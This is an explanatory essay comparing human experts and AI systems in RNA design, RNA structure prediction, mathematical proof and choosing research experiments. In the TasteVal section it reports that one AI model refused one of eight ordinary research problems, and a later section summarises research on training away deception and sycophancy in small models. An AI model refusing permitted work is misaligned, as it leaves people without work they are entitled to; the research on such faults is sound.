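The researchers used machine learning to combine the players' best rules into a program, EteRNABot. In a year of tests on a dozen targets, both the players and EteRNABot significantly outperformed the earlier algorithms. So the researchers could automate some of the players' intuition almost as soon as the players put it into words. But the players had to discover the rules first, and the program could not discover new ones when the targets got harder.

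### Four rounds against AI

In 2024, players in an Eterna series called OpenKnot began to design new pseudoknots accurately. The organizers then invited AI methods to compete with the players. *De novo design of RNA pseudoknots with deep learning* (Townley, Kladwang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 57 targets.

Each design received an OpenKnot score, the percentage of nucleotides whose SHAPE measurement fits the target structure. SHAPE reagents should react with unpaired nucleotides but not paired ones. A score above 90 counted as a success, partly because SHAPE gives the wrong result for about 10% of nucleotides in RNAs with known structures.

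For Round 1, the organizers took 11 targets from natural or synthetic RNAs with known three-dimensional structures and six from players' proposals. Copying a known sequence often didn't help. One target was a riboswitch, an RNA that changes shape when it binds a particular small molecule. Without that molecule, a long stem in the natural version mostly didn't form. Every design that kept more than 90% of the natural sequence scored below 80, while many of the best designs shared less than half of it.

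Players combined the game's tools with intuition and various personal strategies, and many of their designs scored above 90. Five of the six AI methods did worse than the players. The exception was MPNN-fixbb, which is related to the protein-design program ProteinMPNN.

After Round 1, the researchers noticed that a neural network called RNet could have predicted most of these results. RNet, which had learned from chemical mapping of about a million earlier RNAs, predicts a sequence's SHAPE measurements. Scores calculated from its predictions largely matched the laboratory scores, especially for bad designs, so designers could use RNet to discard bad designs before anyone made them.

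In Round 2 the organizers reused the 17 targets from Round 1. Players could now consult RNet inside the game, and the AI developers had revised their methods to use it too. The players and every AI method tested scored above 90 on at least 80% of the targets they attempted, with no statistically significant difference between them. RNet may not fully explain these scores, since everyone had also seen the Round 1 results.

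Rounds 3 and 4 removed that advantage by using new targets. Only five of the 20 in Round 3 came from RNAs with known three-dimensional structures, which made it harder for an AI method to succeed by relying on memorized training data. Another five came from a database of natural pseudoknots and ten from players' proposals. Round 4 used longer molecules from similar sources, and the designers' starting sequences succeeded on only four of its 20 targets.

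| Round | Targets | Players | AI methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, up to 11 with known 3D structures | ahead | five of six behind the players |
| 2 | the same 17, with RNet | at least 80% solved | at least 80% solved by each method |
| 3 | 20 new, up to 100 nucleotides | 19 solved | 19 solved between them |
| 4 | 20 new, 117 to 240 nucleotides | 19 solved | 19 solved between them |

Only one target in the contest, in Round 3, was solved by neither the players nor the AI methods, so in Round 4 each side must have missed a target that the other solved. This weakly suggests that their strengths are complementary, but two targets are far too few to support a conclusion.

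### How close was the tie?

The contest could have missed a fairly large difference, such as four targets out of 20 (20 percentage points). Townley and colleagues compared AI methods with each other by looking at the targets that one method solved and the other did not. If one side in the contest solved four such targets and the other none, the difference would fall short of the usual standard for significance on that test, because two equally good sides would produce the same result by chance one time in 16.

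The number of attempts also affects the comparison. In Round 1, each AI method and each player could submit up to 20 designs. If 5% of a group's designs work, 20 independent tries at a target give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 tries give more than 99%. Two groups that both solve 19 of 20 targets could therefore have very different success rates per design. Comparing all the players pooled together with a single AI method favours the players. Pooling the AI methods too is fairer, but it pushes both sides close to the maximum.

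In Round 4, a version of one AI method, Struct2SeQ-SHAPE, significantly outperformed the other AI methods, but its makers submitted its designs after the organizers had released the first results, so they had extra time to develop it.

From Round 2 onwards the players had RNet, so the contest compared people using RNet with other programs using RNet. This comes close to testing whether people add value. People made no detectable difference to how many targets were solved. But the organizers did not give the two sides equal time and computing power, and nobody entered a team of players who tried to improve the AI methods' designs.

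### Checking the pairs

A SHAPE measurement shows whether a nucleotide is likely to be paired, but not which nucleotide it is paired with, so a sequence could produce the right pattern with the wrong pairs. This was a danger because both sides had been using RNet, which was trained on the same kind of measurement, to choose designs that would score well. Foldit players had already shown how easily people seeking points can produce designs that exploit the score.

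Townley and colleagues therefore tested the pairs with mutations. If two nucleotides are partners, changing one should break the pair and disturb the SHAPE pattern nearby. Then changing the other to match, so that a C–G pair becomes G–C, should restore the original pattern. They did this for the 20 targets of Round 3, using more than 10,000 sequences, and counted a design as successful if the test confirmed at least 80% of its stems.

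The AI methods succeeded on 18 of the 20 targets (90%) and the players on 15 (75%). A difference of three targets out of 20 is too small to be statistically significant. Even if the AI methods had solved every target the players solved, plus three more, chance alone would produce such a result one time in eight. The researchers also tested one design per target from the players but one from each AI method, which would have favoured the AI side if the 90% combines several methods. The result is good evidence that the AI methods' designs did not just score well on SHAPE without folding correctly, but weak evidence that they were better than the players' designs.

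For one target, Kissing Multiloops, the researchers also looked at the molecules' three-dimensional shapes by cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which combines electron images of many frozen copies of a molecule. A player had proposed this target, a pseudoknot with seven stems, and the researchers chose it because its short linkers would probably hold it rigid enough to image.

They prepared eight sequences. Four, including the players' best design, clumped together or failed to fold during purification and were never examined under the microscope. A fifth formed all seven stems, but two copies of the molecule had joined together. The other three, all from AI methods, folded as single molecules with all seven stems in place. One failed design for one target is weak evidence about players, especially since designs from two programs failed at the same stage.

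AlphaFold 3, which also handles RNA, had predicted a different overall shape for these molecules from the one in the images. The two sharpest images also showed extra contacts, outside the usual base pairs, that the AI methods did not appear to have designed. So the AI methods had produced well-ordered molecules whose shapes no available program could predict reliably. They had matched expert players at choosing sequences even though the problem of RNA structure remained unsolved.

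### Supplying the problems and the data

Players had contributed to the AI methods' success before the contest began. RNet learned from chemical mapping data that researchers had collected through Eterna, including data on many RNAs that players had designed. Struct2SeQ, one of the leading AI methods, learned to design RNAs by trial and error, using only RNet to score its attempts. It may therefore have benefited greatly from players' work without imitating how they design.

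It is hard to say how much the players contributed to RNet's performance. AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could produce unlimited data by playing itself. RNA has no such rules, so someone has to make molecules and measure them. But a program could have chosen which sequences to measure. Training one copy of RNet on players' designs and another on the same number of program-generated sequences would show whether the players' choices made the data more useful. The players' contribution is also getting harder to isolate as the dataset grows. NVIDIA, which supplied computing for the work, describes a training set of 40 million sequences for RNet's successor, drawn from Eterna and from contests on the data-science website Kaggle.

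Players also proposed six of the 17 targets in the first two rounds and half of those in Round 3. A useful target has to be difficult but possible, and players had a feel for this from their own near misses. The six early proposals came from designs that had partly worked.

Programs are beginning to invent structures too. Rosetta Commons' *RFDpoly for design of RNA, DNA, and biopolymers is now available* (2025) describes a program that generates new three-dimensional RNA backbones, for which a second program chooses the sequences. On most of the OpenKnot targets tested, at least one resulting design beat both the natural sequence and redesigns based on the known structure. For longer molecules, RFDpoly produced arrangements unlike known ones, which AlphaFold 3 predicted would fold reliably. That prediction is weak evidence, given how AlphaFold 3 did on Kissing Multiloops. Still, players no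 longer seem to be the only ones who can invent plausible targets, though this doesn't show that programs can decide which RNAs are worth having.

### Predicting RNA structures

Human experts kept their lead longer in the reverse problem, predicting an RNA's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. By 2020 AlphaFold could predict the structures of many single proteins with about the same accuracy as experiments. But when the blind challenge CASP first included RNA in 2022, the four highest-ranked RNA groups did not use deep learning, and the groups that did were significantly worse.

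RNA is harder partly because its backbone is flexible, it forms many unusual base pairs, and the surrounding water and ions strongly influence it, according to *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*. There are also far fewer known structures to learn from, according to Virginia Tech's *Computer scientists develop a new AI tool that rivals AlphaFold 3* (2026). A synthetic RNA also has no natural relatives whose sequences could give clues to its shape.

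CASP accepts predictions from servers, which must answer automatically, and from expert groups, which can use any program and then apply their own judgment. Comparing them gives a rough idea of what people add to programs, although each group uses different programs. The RNA ranking in the 2024 challenge, CASP16, was based on how many standard deviations each group's models were above the average for the same target, adding up only the positive scores. According to CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis*, the expert group Vfold came first with 26.4 points, and two more expert groups had about 23 each. An automated entry, Yang-Server, was fourth with 17.6. Yang Lab's *trRosettaRNA News* (2026) lists it as the best of 16 servers.

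The experts did lead, but no group did well. In *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues used the TM-score, a measure of similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. No group's prediction scored above 0.8 for natural RNAs of a kind not seen before.

A 2025 Kaggle contest closed much of the gap. More than 1,700 teams submitted code to predict 43 structures that were not yet public. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (2025) reports that the three best programs scored within statistical error of the CASP16 winners. As with the pseudoknots, this is stronger evidence against a large difference than for equality.

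The winning program searched for templates, known structures that resemble parts of the new molecule, and built its prediction from them without deep learning. Machines caught up partly because someone wrote an effective program for a method human modellers had used for years, much as EteRNABot's makers had done with the players' rules. After the contest, the organizers combined the template search with other entrants' ideas in a model called RNAPro, which did better than any single entry. But they tested it on the structures used in the contest, so the result is weaker evidence than a blind test would be.

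The experts' skill also depended on templates. CASP (2026) concluded from CASP16 and the Kaggle contest that deep learning was usually no better than classical methods for RNA, and that both failed badly when no related structure was known. Experts were evidently better at using sparse clues, but their intuition could not replace missing ones.

The next comparison is CASP17, whose conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. Partway through the season, CASP had registered 195 expert groups and 74 servers and had released 35 RNA targets, so it should be a better test than the earlier rounds. The first news from Rome is mostly about proteins. Xinhua (2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places with a system that runs many prediction programs and selects among their answers. The team ranked first among the servers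 for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. An expert group may have done better on those, but Xinhua does not give the overall ranking or any ranking for RNA alone.

One CASP17 entry could make the distinction between experts and servers less meaningful. Toolome's *Nucleo* describes an RNA prediction model from the Stanford laboratory of Rhiju Das, a founder of Eterna. The laboratory used the model with an AI coding agent that researched each target, prepared the inputs and chose among the predictions, as members of an expert group do. If the agent did this as well as people, experts could lose their lead even where structures remain scarce.

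### What happens when the data arrive?

The players' lead in pseudoknot design disappeared soon after both sides gained access to RNet, a model trained on a million mapping measurements. The timing alone does not prove that the data were responsible, because the AI methods also improved in other ways between rounds. Struct2SeQ is stronger evidence because it learned only from RNet's predictions and became one of the best AI methods. The mapping data must therefore have contained most of what a program needed to design at the players' level.

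The missing data had seemed to be three-dimensional structures of RNA, which are slow and expensive to determine and still scarce. SHAPE gives much cruder information, but a laboratory can use it to measure a million molecules. The shortage of detailed structures kept the players ahead only until researchers found that this cheaper measurement was good enough for the task.

People probably stayed ahead of machines for a time because they can learn from less data. By 2014 Eterna players had found useful rules from dozens of rounds of results, when no data set was large enough to train anything like RNet. The comparison is rough, since players also had general knowledge and the game's folding program. Eterna fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuition, but a program can also learn under those conditions if it gets enough examples. Players learned something from each round, and the results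 added to the data that RNet would later learn from.

If this is right, human designers should do best on problems where each experiment is expensive and few results exist yet. One such problem may be designing new RNA enzymes, or RNAs that bind a chosen molecule. Both depend on the fine contacts that the AI methods produced incidentally in Kissing Multiloops. In *RNA Puzzles*, a talk on another series of blind tests, Miao (2026) lists such contacts among the things that recent prediction programs still get wrong. Townley and colleagues also consider deliberately designing them an unsolved problem. Players in their contest did not have to do this either, so the results are no evidence that people would do it better.

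## What do mathematicians add when AI proves the theorems?

In 2021 an AI system could help mathematicians notice a pattern, but the mathematicians had to work out what it meant and prove it. By 2026 AI systems were finding proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations. People took part in most of this work, though how much they contributed varied widely between results.

### From a pattern to a theorem

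Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, described the earlier division of labour. Their clearest example concerns knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops tangled in space. To tell knots apart they use invariants, quantities that do not change when someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the curved space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number that mathematicians can calculate from a drawing of the knot. Two of the paper's authors, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, suspected that the two kinds were connected, but did not know how. The work then went like this:

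1. The team calculated the invariants of a large collection of knots and trained a neural network to predict each signature from the geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, so some connection had to exist.
2. They measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on each geometric invariant. Three numbers mattered far more than the rest, and all three describe the geometry close to the knot.
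3. The mathematicians combined these three into a single new quantity, the "natural slope", and saw that it was roughly twice the signature. They conjectured that the gap between the two could never be much larger than the volume.
4. The conjecture held in several large data sets, but the mathematicians then built unusual knots that broke it. They repaired it by bringing in another invariant, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part.

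The theorem they proved is that, for some constant c and every knot K with this kind of geometry,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

where σ is the signature, vol the volume and inj the injectivity radius.

The network narrowed a long list of quantities to three. People chose the question, invented the slope, found the fault in the first conjecture and wrote the proof. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough for the knot result, without the network.

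### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every positive ε. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model constructed arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

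In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, a panel recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that the model had found the construction autonomously. He added that many people had worked on the problem and made significant progress towards the value Erdős conjectured, which turned out to be wrong. In this case, expert intuition had probably led mathematicians to spend effort trying to prove something false.

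People supplied the question and built on the answer. Erdős wrote down thousands of problems, which the mathematician Tom Bloom later collected in a database. Kontorovich pointed out that a program that solves only 1% of a thousand such problems still produces ten good papers. About a week after the disproof, according to Kontorovich, mathematicians used its ideas to also overturn the expected answer to the sum-product problem, which asks whether a set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products.

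### A counterexample on social media

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points very close together land in different places. According to the conjecture, points far apart must then land in different places too, so another polynomial map can reverse the first.

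Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X on 20 July 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture is false (Monash Lens, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), who checked the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with the work that led to the counterexample. So a person decided that the problem was worth trying, and the AI seems to have done most of the rest.

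### Fluids and a dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as air and water. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the prize rules allow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

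Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a rival proof with Alpöge. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Live Science and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report that Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, and that the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

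The proof cannot show where the idea came from, because it would be equally valid whatever the source. OpenAI's records of what its staff knew and what instructions they gave the agents would be much better evidence. Those details matter because even hearing that two specialists think a particular method will work, without seeing their argument, can save years of trying the wrong ones. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours leave out the step that probably took the most judgment. The agents either found the method themselves or took it from published research if OpenAI's account is correct.

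On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the flow can break down with no outside force, a stronger result. They and Matei Coiculescu proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, describes both proofs as heavily AI-assisted. So even if OpenAI's method began with Buckmaster and Alpöge, AI may have helped develop it.

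### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how much the number of primes up to any point can differ from the expected number. Mathematicians had long assumed it was true.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's unusually specific account of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge set the direction by combining two ideas that had appeared together in a simpler "toy" problem, then found the full-scale problem to match it. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

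Alpöge gives one example. Decades ago, the mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The proof depends on multiplicity, which is how many times a root of a polynomial is repeated, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Studying the primes up to X would take √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this proposal to astonish other mathematicians.

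The project took about six weeks. The timeline in Alpöge's letter starts on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants, so a competitor's AI may have supplied one of the ingredients.

Whether Alpöge added value depends on what Claude would have done without him, given the same computing power. Nobody has reported trying that. His own account suggests that he was important at the beginning and much less so by the end. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and someone guiding a system cannot easily tell what it would have done without them.

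Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, also describes a human attempt at the same theorem, a draft proof of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. Masullo says it is far from ready and has problems. If it holds up, mathematicians will have a readable proof to compare with the AI's, which has been checked but not read.

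| Result | Who posed or chose the problem | Who supplied the method | Who found the proof | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knot signature, 2021 | mathematicians | mathematicians, using a pattern from a network | mathematicians | mathematicians |
| Unit distance | Erdős | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model | mathematicians understood it well enough to reuse it |
| Jacobian conjecture | a long-standing problem, suggested by Mathew | apparently Claude | Claude | Tao and others, with some help from AI |
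| Navier–Stokes with a force | a prize problem, chosen by OpenAI | disputed | OpenAI's agents | unclear |
| Navier–Stokes and Euler without a force | long-standing problems, chosen by mathematicians | mathematicians and AI, shares unclear | mathematicians and AI, shares unclear | unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, chosen by Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | mostly Claude | nobody yet |

People posed every problem in the table, but that is weak evidence that AI cannot pose good ones. Companies pick famous problems because solving them impresses people. A problem needs decades of human attention to become famous, so a good one that an AI system generated this year could not have made the table.

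### What digestion adds

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, uses the word "digestion" for turning a correct proof into something that people understand and can reuse. Tao's own treatment of the Jacobian counterexample is a good illustration, because the result is short enough to print:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, so the map always sends nearby points to different points. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who has taken a university calculus course can check both facts. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

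The check doesn't explain why such a map exists. For a typical map of this degree, the determinant would be a polynomial with well over a thousand nonconstant terms. Here they all cancel, although the map has only a few hundred coefficients to adjust. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao describes this as apparently "a massive miracle" and thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map.

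Tao's explanation starts by multiplying a linear expression L = au + bv by a quadratic expression Q in the same two variables, which gives a cubic. If the cubic is a product of three different linear factors, L could be any of the three, with Q the product of the other two. So three different pairs give the same cubic, which is the kind of collision a counterexample needs.

Pairs can also collide because of scaling. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, and so does multiplying L and dividing Q by a factor close to 1, so some colliding pairs are very close together. Tao rules this out by requiring the resultant of L and Q, a number that is zero exactly when the two share a root, to equal 1. This condition also keeps L's root apart from both of Q's. A small change to the pair then moves the roots only slightly, so it is still clear which of the cubic's three roots belongs to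 L, and nearby pairs never collide.

The pairs form a four-dimensional space, because L and Q have five coefficients in total and the resultant condition removes one dimension. Tao reduces the space to three dimensions by keeping only the pairs whose product has a u²v coefficient of 1. The remaining pairs satisfy two complicated equations and look nothing like ordinary three-dimensional space, but a polynomial change of coordinates turns them into it. In the new coordinates, multiplying L by Q gives the map that Alpöge announced, apart from trivial changes.

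The three colliding points are no longer mysterious. Working back through Tao's coordinates, they are the three ways of picking L from the factors of a single cubic:

u²v − v³/4 = v(u − v/2)(u + v/2)

There are essentially three ways of cutting the space down to three dimensions, and only one of them produces ordinary space. Tao can verify this by calculation but still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. The original puzzle of why a thousand terms should all cancel has become the question of why one particular slice is so simple, which a mathematician can work on. Mathematicians can also try the same construction with other kinds of product, an experiment that the formula alone would not have suggested.

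This digestion wasn't purely human. Tao discussed parts of the problem with an AI chatbot, which also confirmed several calculations. He was rewriting a geometric explanation already in circulation, using less algebraic geometry and more of the estimates familiar to analysts. His post appeared only a day after Alpöge's announcement. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, use a different approach to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but leave its coefficients as an open problem. In Tao's account, the coefficients follow from the construction.

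### Seventeen million lines

At the other extreme, Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper in English. Independent checkers had accepted it by the next day. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge did try to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

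A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. The mathematician Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that hold if the hypothesis is true. The proof establishes all of them. But Tao had said in March that people value such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either.

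The length of the code is a poor guide to how hard the ideas will be to learn. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents needed some 13 million lines to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an argument specialists had understood for decades. Much of the code in such projects spells out background that a mathematician would cite in a sentence. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof massively, "likely immediately", and his outline at least gives them somewhere to start.

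AI may produce more results than mathematicians can digest. OpenAI released 706 results at once on 6 October, in what mathematicians call "The Drop". Tao wrote a long post digesting just one formula, even though it had already been partly explained. Unless AI does more of this work, someone will have to decide which results are worth digesting.

### Is solving problems only a proxy?

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Tao (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. If companies rush to announce solutions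 to show what their systems can do, the medallists argue, nobody isolates the new ideas or credits the earlier work, and mathematicians may lose the habit of passing ideas on to one another. They also say that AI could speed up understanding, depending on what the people who control it decide.

The argument depends on whether a machine's solution is still a sign of new ideas. The solution to the unit distance problem was, since people reused its ideas within about a week. The Jacobian formula had an attractive construction behind it, though nobody could have told from the formula. Two cases are too few to show that machine solutions generally indicate new ideas, especially since mathematicians are more likely to hear about fruitful solutions.

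More than 7,000 people endorsed the declaration within days, but it also drew criticism. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, contains replies from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely build on theorems they have not digested, and no individual can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages. Doğan complains that universities and journals spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they produced, and writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at what those institutions chose to reward.

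Nguyen's example is fair, but it doesn't quite answer the medallists. Nobody understood the whole classification, but specialists understood each part of it because they had written it. When the Riemann proof arrived, it had large parts that no person had written or read.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, begins *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) by recalling his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and looked at the gaps between them, then at the gaps between the gaps. He discovered that repeating this with nth powers always leads to a row in which every number is n factorial, which is 6 for cubes. The case he was trying to prove had been known for more than 200 years, but he didn't realise that, and he learned a lot from trying. So people can still learn from a problem after another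 person or an AI has solved it.

### Could AI do the rest as well?

If AI takes over proving theorems, people might still pose problems, build theories and explain results. But Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, writes in his Windows on Theory essay *Math after AI* that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of these things is "bound to be disappointed". Doğan also asks why AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to do the rest.

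On a panel at the 2026 congress, Akshay Venkatesh, of the Institute for Advanced Study, compared doing mathematics to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, agreed, and said that graduate students arrive brilliant and he teaches them the storytelling. Still, Venkatesh saw no reason why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting. He thought it more useful to ask how machines will change what mathematicians value than whether they can do what mathematicians value now.

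What mathematicians value has changed before. Barak notes that Italian mathematicians in the sixteenth century won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret, and that Euclid is famous less for his discoveries than for organizing what others had found. The profession has moved from solving equations to proving theorems and could presumably move again, though this doesn't guarantee that there will always be another kind of work to move to.

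Another argument depends on how the goal of mathematics is defined, not on predictions about AI. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, quoted by Leiden University (2026), says the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics. Harris (2026) takes the same view in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, and Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that what machines now produce was always the residue of the work, never its real product. If they are right, machines cannot achieve the goal of mathematics alone, because people must also understand the theorems.

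The definition makes people necessary to mathematics only in the way that students are necessary to a lesson. They have to do the learning themselves, but their teacher could be a person or a machine. Barak expects AI to compress its findings into abstractions that people can grasp, much as undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics without repeating the centuries of work behind it. People might then skip some steps of a proof, just as they already trust a computer to multiply two large numbers.

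So far the evidence is mixed. AI failed badly at exposition in the 250,000 pages on the Riemann hypothesis, but that was about the hardest example anyone could choose, and it came within days of the proof. Tao's chatbot was useful on a much easier example. Neither case compares an AI explanation with a human one, though such a comparison would not be difficult to arrange. One group of mathematicians could study a human digest of a new proof while a similar group spent the same length of time on an AI system's digest of it. Both groups could then try a related problem that neither digest mentions. Asking them how well they understood the proof would not be enough, because people's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding.

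People may keep an advantage as explainers for a while because they know from experience where others get lost. Tao replaced algebraic geometry with estimates because he preferred to think that way, and readers with a similar background will find his version easier for the same reason. An AI system can also learn where readers get lost if enough of them tell it.

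## Do people still choose research directions better than AI?

Even if AI can find the proofs and run the experiments, people may still be better at deciding which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Researchers call this ability taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* defines it as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) describe taste as the ability that most governs scientific progress. They say editors and funders use it daily, but nobody had "successfully articulated, taught, or automated" it.

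Taste includes at least three abilities: choosing the next experiment on a given problem, judging an untried proposal, and choosing the goal. A researcher or a program can be good at one of these and poor at another.

### Choosing the next experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. They keep these problems secret so that future models cannot train on them, but they published an extra one they didn't use. The task is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of five billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them predicts good text in all nine as accurately as possible.

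The person or model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code for every participant, ran each experiment on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reported the results, so skilled programmers had no advantage. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

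The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of their two final scores, divided by the time the model took. Whichever finished lower counts as having needed all 40 hours. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes lower, at a score the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

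Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changes the figure. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 wasted fewer experiments, not that its final results were 2.3 times as good. Final results have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. The multiplier also doesn't count how much the model thinks between experiments. That thinking was cheap, though, since an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

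The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

People had no visible advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare the experts' submissions and 540 of the AI submissions with the published literature, and it found no truly new component in any of them. Most submissions from the more efficient AI runs combined known methods, as did 72% of the experts'.

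TasteVal compares people with machines and doesn't include teams of both. An expert who stopped Opus 5.5 from chasing random improvements might make it even more efficient, but nobody has tested this.

### Starting from a person's idea

A second experiment did test whether human ideas improve an AI researcher's results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and checked the model's benchmark scores. The agents usually tried more than 150 methods per fault.

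Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of about six hours of searching.

The agents won by testing more ideas, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and the paper does not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result doesn't show that the agents' ideas were better to begin with, since on six of the seven faults their first idea did not beat the best human one. The researchers could not see their results and revise, while the agents kept the best of many attempts, which also inflates their score through luck.

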